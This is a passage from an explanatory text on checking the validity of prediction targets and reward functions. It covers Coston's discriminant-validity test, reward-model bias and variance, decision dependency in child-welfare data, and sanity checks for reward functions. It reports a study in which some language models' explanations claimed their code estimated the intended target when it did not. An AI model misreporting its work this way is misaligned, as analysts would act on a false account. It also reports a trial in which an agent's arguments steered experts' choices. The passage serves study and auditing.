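| Solved (engineers) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.75 | |
| Pleasant (engineers) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The diagonal contains the reliability of each rating. Customers and engineers agree only moderately about whether the problem was solved (0.35), but customers' answers about solutions correlate strongly with how pleasant they found the assistant (0.70). Customers who enjoy the conversation probably say that everything is fine. They may also like an assistant more because it solved their problem, but this explanation is less likely because engineers saw a much weaker connection between the two qualities (0.30). Customers' answers about solutions lack discriminant validity, which can't be detected from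 their reliability of 0.80.

Real methods often disagree in this way. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, found that scores on practical tests of mathematics and science depended on both the tasks and the method of assessment, and that different methods did not converge. *Modeling unit non-response and validity of online teaching evaluation in higher education* credits generalizability theory with removing the traditional distinction between reliability and validity. That is reasonable up to a point if an auditor treats the method as another facet and measures agreement across methods, but a fault shared by all the methods would still look like part of the true score.

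### Testing what a score predicts best

The matrix requires at least two measures of each quality, and developers often have only one. Coston devised a test that can work with fewer. The auditor needs one or more *permissible proxies*, outcomes that reasonably stand in for the goal, and an *impermissible proxy*, something the score should not mainly predict. For a help-desk score, the permissible proxy might be a customer's report that the problem is solved, and the impermissible one might be that the customer gave up.

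1. Set aside some cases and use them to convert the score into a probability of each outcome separately. This is the calibration step.
2. For each remaining case, calculate the loss for each outcome, which is a penalty for the difference between the probability and what happened.
3. Subtract the loss for the permissible proxy from the loss for the impermissible one.
4. Test the null hypothesis that the score predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as the permissible one, which means that the average difference is zero or less.

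Suppose a ticket's score converts to an 80% chance of a solution and a 30% chance that the customer gives up. The assistant solves the problem and the customer doesn't give up. The squared-error losses are (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09, so the difference is 0.05 in favour of the permissible proxy. If the differences across all tickets are large and consistent enough to reject the null hypothesis, the test establishes discriminant validity with respect to giving up. A valid score may still predict some giving up, because people are more likely to give up when their problem isn't solved, but it has to predict solutions better.

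When there are several permissible proxies, the auditor ranks the losses within each case. If the score doesn't distinguish between the outcomes, the impermissible proxy should be as likely to have the lowest loss as any other.

Coston applied this version to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. When the impermissible proxy was gender, gender was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%, so the test established discriminant validity. When the impermissible proxy was race, race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students, and the test did not establish it. A model trained to hide information about race also failed the test for race. Its scores correlated less with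 race (0.10) than with the permissible outcomes (0.14 to 0.21), so an auditor who looked only at correlations might have approved it.

The race result needs some caution, because 93% of the students in the data were white. Even a useless score, once calibrated, would give everyone a 93% chance of being white. Its average log loss, the penalty used in this analysis, would be about 0.25, compared with 0.69 for an outcome that half of the students have. Calibration corrects probabilities that are too high or too low, but it doesn't remove this difference. Another measure, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, supports the result for the original model. That model's score ranks a white student above a non-white student 89% of the time, a student who passed the bar above one who didn't 76% of the time, and a student with good first-year grades above one without them 63% of the time.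 The lopsided data may explain more of the result for the model trained to hide race.

Coston also tested COMPAS, the program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The permissible proxy was a new arrest within two years, and the impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. The test did not establish discriminant validity for age or race. The p-value was close to 1 for age and 0.0255 for race, just above the 0.025 threshold Coston used to account for testing two hypotheses.

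This doesn't show that COMPAS is a measure of age or race. The procedure limits only the risk of passing a bad score, so it can still fail a good one, especially with a small sample. Coston therefore treats a failed test as inconclusive and recommends collecting more data first. If the score still fails, the developers shouldn't keep adjusting the model until it passes.

Passing the test would also have been limited evidence. COMPAS could predict arrests much better than it predicts race even if arrests were a poor measure of crime, because the test doesn't check whether the permissible proxy is a good one. The data also exclude defendants who stayed in jail and had no opportunity to reoffend, although courts use the scores to help decide whom to release.

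### Are stronger reward models less biased?

A reward model that scores well on a general benchmark might still reward stereotypes. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models, 24 of which had published results on RewardBench. One of their tests, StereoSet, pairs a stereotypical continuation of a short text with one that goes against the stereotype, and records which one the reward model scores higher.

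The averages hid large differences between categories. Skywork-8B, a leading reward model, chose the anti-stereotypical continuation 60% of the time for religion and 57% for race, but 42% for professions and 36% for gender. These opposite tendencies cancelled out to give an overall rate of 49%, which looks neutral.

Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion more (rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52). The correlation for gender was −0.37, which could be due to chance with only 24 models. The correlations for race and religion came mostly from differences between model families and disappeared within families. A developer who improves one model's benchmark score therefore has little reason to expect less racial bias.

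Two tests of gender bias disagreed, which is the kind of disagreement Campbell and Fiske's matrix would expose. The reward model ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns on WinoGender, yet it chose the gender stereotype in about two-thirds of the StereoSet pairs. Across 16 dedicated reward models, the sizes of the two biases had a rank correlation of only 0.38. A preference for one pronoun and a preference for stereotypes may be different qualities, although people call both gender bias.

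Avoiding stereotypes can also be a sign of a different fault. One model, InternLM2-7B, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. With an explicit instruction to continue the text, it preferred the relevant sentence in most pairs, so the finding depends on how the task is worded. The study measured only reward model scores and did not train language models to see whether the biases carry over.

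### Variance and the speed of learning

Variance matters for reward models in another way. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied *reward variance*, which is how much the rewards differ among the answers a language model is likely to give to the same prompt. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of three answers. One reward model gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, from worst to best. Another gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and uses the rest of its scale for answers the language model almost never writes. Both rank the three answers correctly, but the reward variance is about 0.17 for the first and 0.00007 for the second.

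Reinforcement learning is slow when the language model's likely answers have nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues proved that, as the variance of the scores shrinks, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In the example, the variance is 2,500 times smaller for the second reward model, so this minimum time is about 14 times longer. The variance also depends on which answers the language model tends to write, so the same reward model may train one language model quickly and another slowly. This may help explain why the best reward model for Tulu was not the one with the highest benchmark score.

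In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models. One was designed to be perfectly accurate but have low variance, and it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. A measure combining the two had the highest correlation, 0.94. At first, training on some imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward, but with longer training the gains from such models level off sooner, and the language model can start to get worse. The "true" reward in this experiment was another reward model, ArmoRM, so the results concern how fast a language model's ArmoRM score improves.

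A language model can learn quickly and still learn the wrong thing. If the first reward model gave 1 to the worst answer and 0 to the best, its variance would still be 0.17, and a language model trained on it would learn to give the worst answer just as quickly. Razin and colleagues saw a milder case when they compared four publicly available reward models. The one with the highest variance, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the largest gains in its own reward for every language model they tried, but it was inaccurate, and those gains did not lead to a higher true reward.

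## Does the recorded outcome fit the decision it will guide?

A recorded outcome can be accurate and close to the goal and still be the wrong thing to predict. When someone calls a child-welfare hotline, a worker decides whether to screen the case in for investigation, which may lead to services for the family, or to screen it out. The worker needs to know how much danger the child will be in if the agency does nothing. But the agency's records show what happened to earlier children after workers had made their decisions. If services protected a child, a dangerous case looks safe in the records. This is *decision dependency*, the subject of Zhang and Coston's study.

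Suppose the agency has records of 1,000 families in each of two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Families that received services | 800 | 100 |
| Harm among them | 80 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| Families that received none | 200 | 900 |
| Harm among them | 100 (50%) | 180 (20%) |
| Recorded harm in the whole group | 180 (18%) | 185 (18.5%) |

A model trained on all these records would rank group 2 as slightly riskier. Yet without services, harm is two and a half times as common in group 1 as in group 2. If workers relied on the model, they might withdraw help from group 1 because that help had lowered the group's recorded harm.

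The model would pass a calibration check against the records, but a model that predicted the rates without services (50% and 20%) would look badly wrong about group 1.

### Estimating the risk without help

Let *X* be what the agency knows about a family before the decision, and *Y* the recorded outcome. Let *D* be 1 if the family received services and 0 if it didn't. *Y*(0) is the outcome the family would have had without services, which nobody can observe for a family that received them. A model trained on all the records estimates

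E[*Y* | *X*]

This is the average recorded outcome among families with features *X*, under whatever mix of decisions workers made in the past. It is the right target if the agency plans to go on deciding as before and wants to know how many cases will come back next year. The hotline worker needs a different quantity:

E[*Y*(0) | *X*]

The simplest way to estimate it is to train only on families that received no services:

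E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y*(0) | *X*, *D* = 0] = E[*Y* | *X*, *D* = 0]

The first step assumes *conditional ignorability*, which means that among families with the same recorded features, those that received services would have faced the same average risk without them as those that received none. The second step assumes *consistency*, which means that a family's recorded outcome is its outcome under the decision it received. This fails if some families listed as receiving no services got the same help from a charity. One family's services also must not affect another family's outcome.

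The method also requires *overlap*. Among every kind of family the agency will use the model for, some must have gone without services, or P(*D* = 0 | *X*) > 0. A help desk breaks this condition if its staff take over every ticket that scores below 70. The records then contain no low-scoring ticket that the assistant handled alone, so a model's predictions for such tickets would be guesses. The company could fill the gap by leaving a few of them, chosen at random, to the assistant.

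A second method gives each unserved family a weight of 1 / P(*D* = 0 | *X*). Only a fifth of group 1 went without services, so each of those families counts five times, and the 100 that came to harm represent 500 out of 1,000. In group 2 each unserved family counts about 1.11 times, so the 180 that came to harm represent 200 out of 1,000. The estimated rates of harm are again 50% and 20%. The weights matter more when a model is too simple to treat the groups separately, because dropping the served families leaves very few from group 1.

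Conditional ignorability is usually the hardest assumption to defend. A hotline worker may hear panic in a caller's voice and never type it into the record. Suppose workers in group 1 sent services to the families that sounded worst, and 60% of those families would have come to harm without help. The true risk is then (0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 58%, so the estimate of 50% is too low.

An auditor can calculate how much the ranking depends on the assumption. If she assumes nothing about how the served families would have fared without help, the risk is between 10% and 90% in group 1 and between 18% and 28% in group 2. These ranges overlap, so she can't rank the groups from the records alone. Sampling error aside, group 1 is certainly riskier if more than 22.5% of its served families would have come to harm without help, because its overall risk would then exceed 28%, the top of group 2's range.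 Experienced workers may be able to judge whether that is likely.

### Do language models choose the right target?

Analysts now ask language models to write code for predictive models, and may let the language models choose the target. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic in three settings. In child welfare, the target was the risk that someone would refer the child again within six months if the worker screened the case out. In healthcare, it was a patient's expected cost without a care programme, and in employment, it was a jobseeker's expected earnings without job training.

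Each request described the problem and included a data dictionary and ten example rows. The researchers wrote seven versions of the prompt, with different amounts of guidance, and sent each version to each model 30 times per dataset. A response passed if its code used either of the methods above. It also passed if the code trained a predictor on everyone, with the past decision as an input, and then set that input to "no intervention" for every prediction.

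| Guidance in the prompt | Models tested | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six earlier models | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer models | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the intervention and the use of the predictions | Six earlier models | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the intervention and the use of the predictions | Five newer models | 100% | 99% | 99% |
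| Target, assumption and procedure | Six earlier models | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Five newer models | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, needed only a plain description of the setting. Their 78% pass rate without guidance in the employment setting is less impressive than it looks, because the data come from a job-training study that specialists in causal inference have analysed for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect the models had learned from that literature. Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 30 times in employment but only 7 of 30 times in child welfare.

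An analyst who had overlooked the problem would write a prompt like the one without guidance, which told the models to predict a column called "re-referred". The models that failed could be defended for following that instruction, but the analyst would get back working code for the wrong target.

Some models described the problem in their explanation but left it in their code. Without guidance, this happened in 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, 40% of their healthcare responses and 14% of their employment responses. Of the 86 such responses in child welfare, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention, but an analyst who ran the code without reading the text would miss it.

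False claims are worse, and they were more common among the earlier models. When prompts described the setting in ordinary language, 8.1% of those models' responses claimed to estimate the intended target when the code didn't or when the explanation misdescribed the code, compared with 3.8% without guidance. Perhaps the fuller prompts gave the models a description of the target to repeat. The newer models' rates were 0.15% and 1.1%, respectively.

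When the prompt told the models to train on untreated cases, nearly all of them did so. But among the responses whose code passed, only 2.4% from the earlier models and 21.1% from the newer ones named any assumption that the method requires. A response that named none would give an analyst no reason to ask what the hotline workers had heard on the phone.

Zhang and Coston didn't run the code, so their results don't show how much the wrong target would have changed the predictions. In the healthcare data, only about 0.9% of patients had enrolled in the programme, and the two targets may be nearly the same for most patients. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses, but it agreed with one of the researchers on whether the code passed in 104 of the 105 newer responses they checked. Even when the code passes, the healthcare target is flawed because cost is a poor measure of how ill someone is.

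### Would an expert overrule the agent?

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) introduces the randomised trial in which 92% of analysts adopted the outcome measure their AI agent favoured. The trial tested the common assumption that experts who work with an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the full account.

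Fifty practitioners of causal inference used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to extend an advisory programme. They had to decide how to measure productivity, which method of comparison to use, which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight the data. Each decision had two defensible options, and the agent made the best honest case for whichever one a coin flip selected. Participants, who didn't know about the coin flips, chose the option it argued for 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

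Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected participants from the agent's influence. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* that participants who had already stated a preference changed it 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. When participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

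The agent's direct influence on that recommendation was weaker. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of participants recommended this, compared with 36% when it didn't, and the estimated effect could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But participants based their advice on figures that the earlier choices had already shaped. In an exploratory analysis, the options that the coin flips had assigned for those four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

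None of this shows that the participants made mistakes, because both options were defensible and the agent's arguments may have been good. The trial also doesn't test whether experts would accept an invalid target. Mediafax reports that 3 of the 50 made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of 11 analysts who chose to work without an agent, though those 11 were less experienced on average. The danger for an audit is that analysts who use the same agent may all settle on the same target and then have less reason to notice that there was a choice.

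An analyst should write down the target before she consults an agent. Many participants abandoned a preference they had already stated, so she could also ask the agent to argue for the alternative before she decides.

### How people choose targets in practice

Data scientists often have to start with data that someone else collected for another purpose, rather than choosing a quality and then finding a way to measure it, as measurement theory prescribes. For research published in 2019, Samir Passi and Solon Barocas observed a company's data science team for eighteen months. The team kept changing what it would predict as it learned which data were available and which outcomes it could predict. Passi and Barocas described this work as a negotiated translation between the organisation's goals and a prediction task.

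Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. *Bricolage* is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand. The researchers identified five ways participants built or repaired a target.

| Strategy | What a participant did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Borrowed the usual accuracy measure for an essay-scoring tool | The most accurate model almost never gave the top mark, and some pupils submitted dozens of attempts to get it |
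| Composing | Defined "work ethic" as the gap between students' grades and the grades their test scores predicted | Students with low scores were more willing to copy homework |
| Swapping | Replaced heart disease with kidney disease as the complication of diabetes to predict | Prediction became easier, but the inputs were closely related to the new outcome |
| Bridging | Used pupils' work in an early lesson to estimate their reading ability | The estimates agreed reasonably well with reading tests from the few schools that had them |
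| Refining | Revised the definitions of animal diseases with a vet 20 to 30 times | The participant accepted about 10% of wrong labels |

The participants weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and how easily a target would transfer to other places. One participant wouldn't continue with a project unless the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one at least 70% of the time. Nobody had a similar cut-off for validity, and several participants relaxed their standards for it when a more valid target would have been expensive or hard to explain. This gives outcomes that are easy to predict an advantage over outcomes that are closer to the goal.

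The participants checked validity, though mostly without using the word. One pointed out that a patient may spend twelve hours in an emergency department because the department is short-staffed. Another printed out essays and asked former teachers to explain each mark. Others compared the rate of a disease in their data with the rate they expected, or checked whether a model's output saved doctors time. These checks can expose a bad label. The copied homework is weaker support, because illness or a part-time job can also lower a student's grades.

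Checks like these can easily miss decision dependency. A recorded harm rate of 18% might match what the agency expected, and a review of individual families would confirm that the records were accurate. One participant found a related fault in a model meant to identify patients at risk of coeliac disease. The model predicted test results well, but doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team found no remedy and ended the project. The researchers recruited their fifteen participants through professional networks, so we can't infer from them how often teams find such faults, or how often they end a project after finding one.

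### Questions to ask before building the model

The participant found the coeliac fault by asking how patients came to be in the data. In 2023, Amanda Coston and four colleagues published a framework intended to make such questions routine. It applies ideas from validity theory to predictive algorithms, including construct validity, internal validity (whether there is a defensible causal link between the inputs and the target) and external validity (whether the model will work where people use it). An auditor can use the following procedure, which combines the framework with Zhang and Coston's advice on reviewing code.

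1. Write down the decision and the quantity it requires. For the hotline, this is a child's risk of harm if the worker screens the case out.
2. Ask whether the recorded outcome represents that harm. A second referral leaves out harm that nobody reports and includes mistaken calls.
3. Ask whether past decisions changed the outcome, or determined whether anyone recorded it. Services do the first, and selective testing for coeliac disease did the second.
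4. Compare the people in the records with the people the model will score, and look for changes in policy or data collection since the records began.
5. Check that every input is available before the decision and isn't just another form of the outcome, as some of the kidney measurements may have been.
6. State the assumptions that connect the records to the target, and ask the people who made the past decisions whether they are plausible.
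7. Read the code. Find which columns it uses for the outcome, the inputs and the past decision, which cases it trains on, how it weights them and how it makes predictions. Compare all this with the target from step 1.

Zhang and Coston have not tested their advice with working analysts. They point out that a valid procedure doesn't justify using the model, and that scoring families raises concerns about surveillance and institutional power.

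If the hotline workers say they often acted on things they never recorded, the agency needs better evidence than its existing files. It can't withhold services at random from children who may be in danger. But if calls reach workers more or less at random, and some workers screen in far more cases than others, the agency can compare outcomes for similar families who reached each kind of worker. This would give some indication of how families that most workers would have helped fare without services.

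## How can a reward function be checked?

Developers usually check a reward function by training a system on it and watching what the system does. This is slow, and if the system behaves badly, they can't easily tell whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Other checks examine the reward itself.

The numbers in a reward function are hard to judge by reading them, because reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the total reward, or *return*, that it collects across all steps. So the effect of a penalty of 10 for a collision depends on what else the system can gain or lose on the same trip.

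### Checks that need only arithmetic

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight sanity checks and applied them to reward functions from 19 publications on self-driving cars. They examined ten of the publications closely, usually by writing to the researchers responsible. Nine of those ten gave enough information to calculate the return for a crash.

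| What the auditor asks | Finding or example from driving |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | Yes in 13 of 19 publications, for example through a penalty for changing lanes |
| Does it rank two trips in an order that people would reject? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate more risk than people do? | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
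| Does it encourage a loophole that a trained system has found? | No disastrous cases, though one racing car kept to the middle of the track when a better line existed |
| Does it leave out something people care about? | Example: a reward for progress that ignores passengers' comfort |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Example: penalties for collisions and for repair costs both count damage to the car |
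| Did the designers adjust it until the system behaved well? | Yes in all 8 cases where the researchers described their process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes in 9 of 10 publications |

A reward function that fails any of the top four checks has a fault, and one that fails any of the others needs a closer look.

The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, fails the ranking check. It gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck, so a wreck lowers the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route collects about 501 points, while a parked car collects none. The crash also ends the trip and forfeits the points for the second half, so training would still teach the car to avoid crashes where it could. But the car would score more by setting off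 than by staying parked, even in fog so thick that it was certain to crash.

A reward that passes the ranking check can still tolerate far too much risk. In 2018, David Isele and colleagues trained a simulated car to cross road junctions. Their reward was −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds, that a crash happens halfway through it, and that a parked car waits out the 20-second time limit. The returns are then:

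- successful crossing: (20 × −0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- crash: (10 × −0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- staying parked: 100 × −0.01 = −1

Let *q* be the share of trips that end in a crash. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

(1 − *q*) × 0.8 + *q* × (−10.1) = −1

which gives *q* = 1.8 / 10.9, or about 0.165. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one trip in seven does better than a car that never moves, and the break-even point is about one crash in six trips.

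A designer can use the same equation to work out how large the penalty should be. To move the break-even point to one crash in 10,000 crossings, the collision penalty would have to be about 18,000 instead of 10. Giving the car more time to be careful also makes the reward more tolerant of crashes, even if the penalty doesn't change. At junctions where the car's view was blocked, Isele's team allowed 60 seconds, so a car that stayed parked lost 3 points. If the other figures stayed the same, the break-even point would rise to about one crash in three trips.

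Even the most cautious of the nine rewards favoured driving over parking for a car with 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. The calculations also rest on assumed speeds and distances, but these would have to be very wrong to account for a gap that large.

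Some designers might defend the small penalties because a car that is still learning crashes often, and with a large penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Either way, the designers would have to decide the proper value and keep it separate from the temporary aids to learning.

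### Designing rewards by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They wrote a reward, trained a system, watched it and changed the reward. A reward designed this way may suit one learning algorithm in one setting but misstate the task elsewhere.

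Booth and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step specifies the task correctly.

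Thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm. The researchers then calculated which behaviour would earn the most under each person's reward, so a weak learning algorithm couldn't affect the result. 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Overall, 53% of the participants had written a reward that misstated the task.

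The main cause was that people rated each state separately and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers seem reasonable as ratings of how pleasant each state is, but under this reward the agent does best by staying at the water and never eating. It can earn 0.3 on most steps by drinking there, while walking to the food risks a long spell at −1. Overall, 83% of participants rated states separately, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

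Many participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Among the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, Booth and colleagues found that 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the researchers had asked for the best combination of reward and algorithm. But a reward fitted to one algorithm becomes a problem when someone reuses it with a different one or uses it to compare algorithms.

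In a larger experiment without participants, the researchers tried 5,196 rewards with one algorithm and varied its settings. The rankings of the rewards under different settings had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.12. Chance explains some of the disagreement, since each result averaged just ten runs, but the largest differences persisted in 1,000 further runs.

These findings come from one toy task with a known right answer. Still, an auditor can often build a simplified version of a real task and calculate the best behaviour under the proposed reward. She should try several layouts, because most of the faulty rewards in the study worked in the easy layouts.

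### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

Real tasks seldom have a known right answer, but people can often say which of two attempts was better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used such judgements to calculate a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, such as a single drive. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the auditor checks whether the reward function puts each pair in the same order:

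coefficient = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X₀*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y₀*))

*P* is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X₀* is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y₀* is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Reward model benchmarks count agreement with human choices in a similar way.

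In an example from driving, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A risky drive, which arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, has an average return of (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −50) = 4. The reward therefore ranks the risky drive above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The four options make six pairs. The reward function and most people would order five of them the same way and one differently, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

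The coefficient treats every disagreement as equally serious. Suppose the auditor adds eight uncontroversial drives, and the reward ranks all the new pairs as the person does. The coefficient rises to 0.97 over 66 pairs, but the same reward still ranks a drive with a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying at home. The auditor should read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for a version of Booth's food-and-water world. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a chart of where the rankings differed. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own scoring rule, so it was correct by design, which a real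 expert can't guarantee.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used human judgements and a harder task. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven practitioners then tried to set the eight weights in the lander's reward function to match that researcher's preferences. All eleven saw the return for each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Systems trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The researchers report the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with groups this small, one or two people could account for much of it.

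The same team also trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. For these models, a high coefficient on the training comparisons is not independent evidence that the reward is right, so an auditor would need new comparisons. Those comparisons would also need to cover varied behaviour, because agreement about ordinary drives is little evidence of how the reward scores strange ones, which a system trained to maximise the reward may well find.

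### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If people already have a reward function they trust, they can measure how far a new one is from it without training anything. The measure has to ignore differences that can't affect behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change how all possible behaviours rank.

*Potential-based shaping*, a common way to speed up learning, also leaves the order unchanged. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds an extra reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s′*:

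*r′* = *r* + *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here *γ* is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If the potential is higher nearer the destination, the car gains points as it approaches and loses them as it moves away, so it gains nothing by driving in circles. Over an endless run, all the extra terms cancel except −Φ(*s₀*), the potential of the starting state, so every behaviour that starts in the same place loses the same amount.

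When a run ends, the potential of the final state stays in the total reward. CARLA's points for progress have this problem, since a car that crashes halfway keeps the 500 points for the first half. To make such points harmless, the designer would have to give every ending the same potential, whether the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time.

In 2021, Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It converts both rewards to a standard form that removes any shaping, then calculates the correlation *ρ* between them over a chosen set of situations:

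distance = √((1 − *ρ*) / 2)

Gleave's team defined a distance between reward functions that is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. They proved that a small distance limits the *regret*, which is how much a person who cares about one reward loses when a system maximises the other. *STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. A small distance limits the worst possible regret, and a large one means that some choice of behaviour would cause substantial regret. These distances also ignore differences that can't matter in the given environment, so calculating them requires knowing what each action leads to.

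Two reward functions can be a small distance apart and still differ in a way that people care about. Suppose the trusted one gives −100 for a crash, 0 for staying parked and 1 for arriving.

| Reward | Crash | Parked | Arrival | EPIC distance from the trusted reward | Break-even crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | −100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 101 |
| Doubled, plus 10 | −190 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 1 in 101 |
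| Lenient | −10 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 in 11 |

The lenient reward is very close to the trusted one on a scale from 0 to 1, but its break-even crash rate is about nine times as high. The guarantees limit regret relative to the size of the rewards, which the crash penalty makes very large here. A car that crashes on one trip in twelve loses only about 7% of the difference between always arriving and always crashing. An auditor who cares about crashes should also calculate the break-even rate.

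Both distances also need a reference reward, and Muslimani and colleagues give this as their reason for not using them to help people design rewards. Someone who already had the right reward would use it. The distances are more useful for checking whether an edited or shaped reward still matches the original, or for testing a method of learning rewards in a simulation where the researchers know the correct reward.

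### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An auditor may have only a record of what a system does, with no written reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers infer a reward that would explain the system's behaviour, but many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no other behaviour would earn more.

Suppose every ticket in the help desk's records ended with the customer confirming that the advice had worked. The records would fit a reward for closing tickets and a reward for solving problems equally well. Records of a few customers who stopped replying might show which reward fits better.

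*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports a range of candidate rewards and how uncertain they are. Its method for language models has four steps.

1. Collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from the model before training and one from the model after it.
2. Assume that the training favoured the later answers, and estimate which weights on features of the text would give those answers higher scores. Begin with a wide range of possible weights and narrow it with each batch of pairs.
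3. Check whether the uncertainty rises for unusual prompts, where the estimate deserves less trust.
4. Train the original model on the average of the candidate rewards, and see whether it comes to behave like the trained one.

The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to be less toxic. They used a known toxicity classifier as the reward, so they could compare the inferred reward with the real one. The range of candidate rewards narrowed over five batches. From the second batch onwards, training on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the real reward. Training on the reward inferred from the first batch alone produced repetitive text that wandered off topic or stopped abruptly.

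Helpfulness was harder to recover. The inferred reward scored the later answer higher in 72.5% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion. The method can also only infer rewards that are weighted sums of fixed text features. If the real reward doesn't have that form, more data could narrow the range of inferred rewards around a wrong one.

Even a perfect inference would only recover the objective that fits the model's behaviour, which may not be the one people should want. If the toxicity classifier had penalised harmless slang, the trained models would have learned to avoid slang, and a successful audit would have recovered that penalty. An auditor would still have to compare the recovered reward with the intended goal. The method is most useful when developers haven't disclosed the reward, or when they suspect a model has learned something different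 from what they rewarded.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

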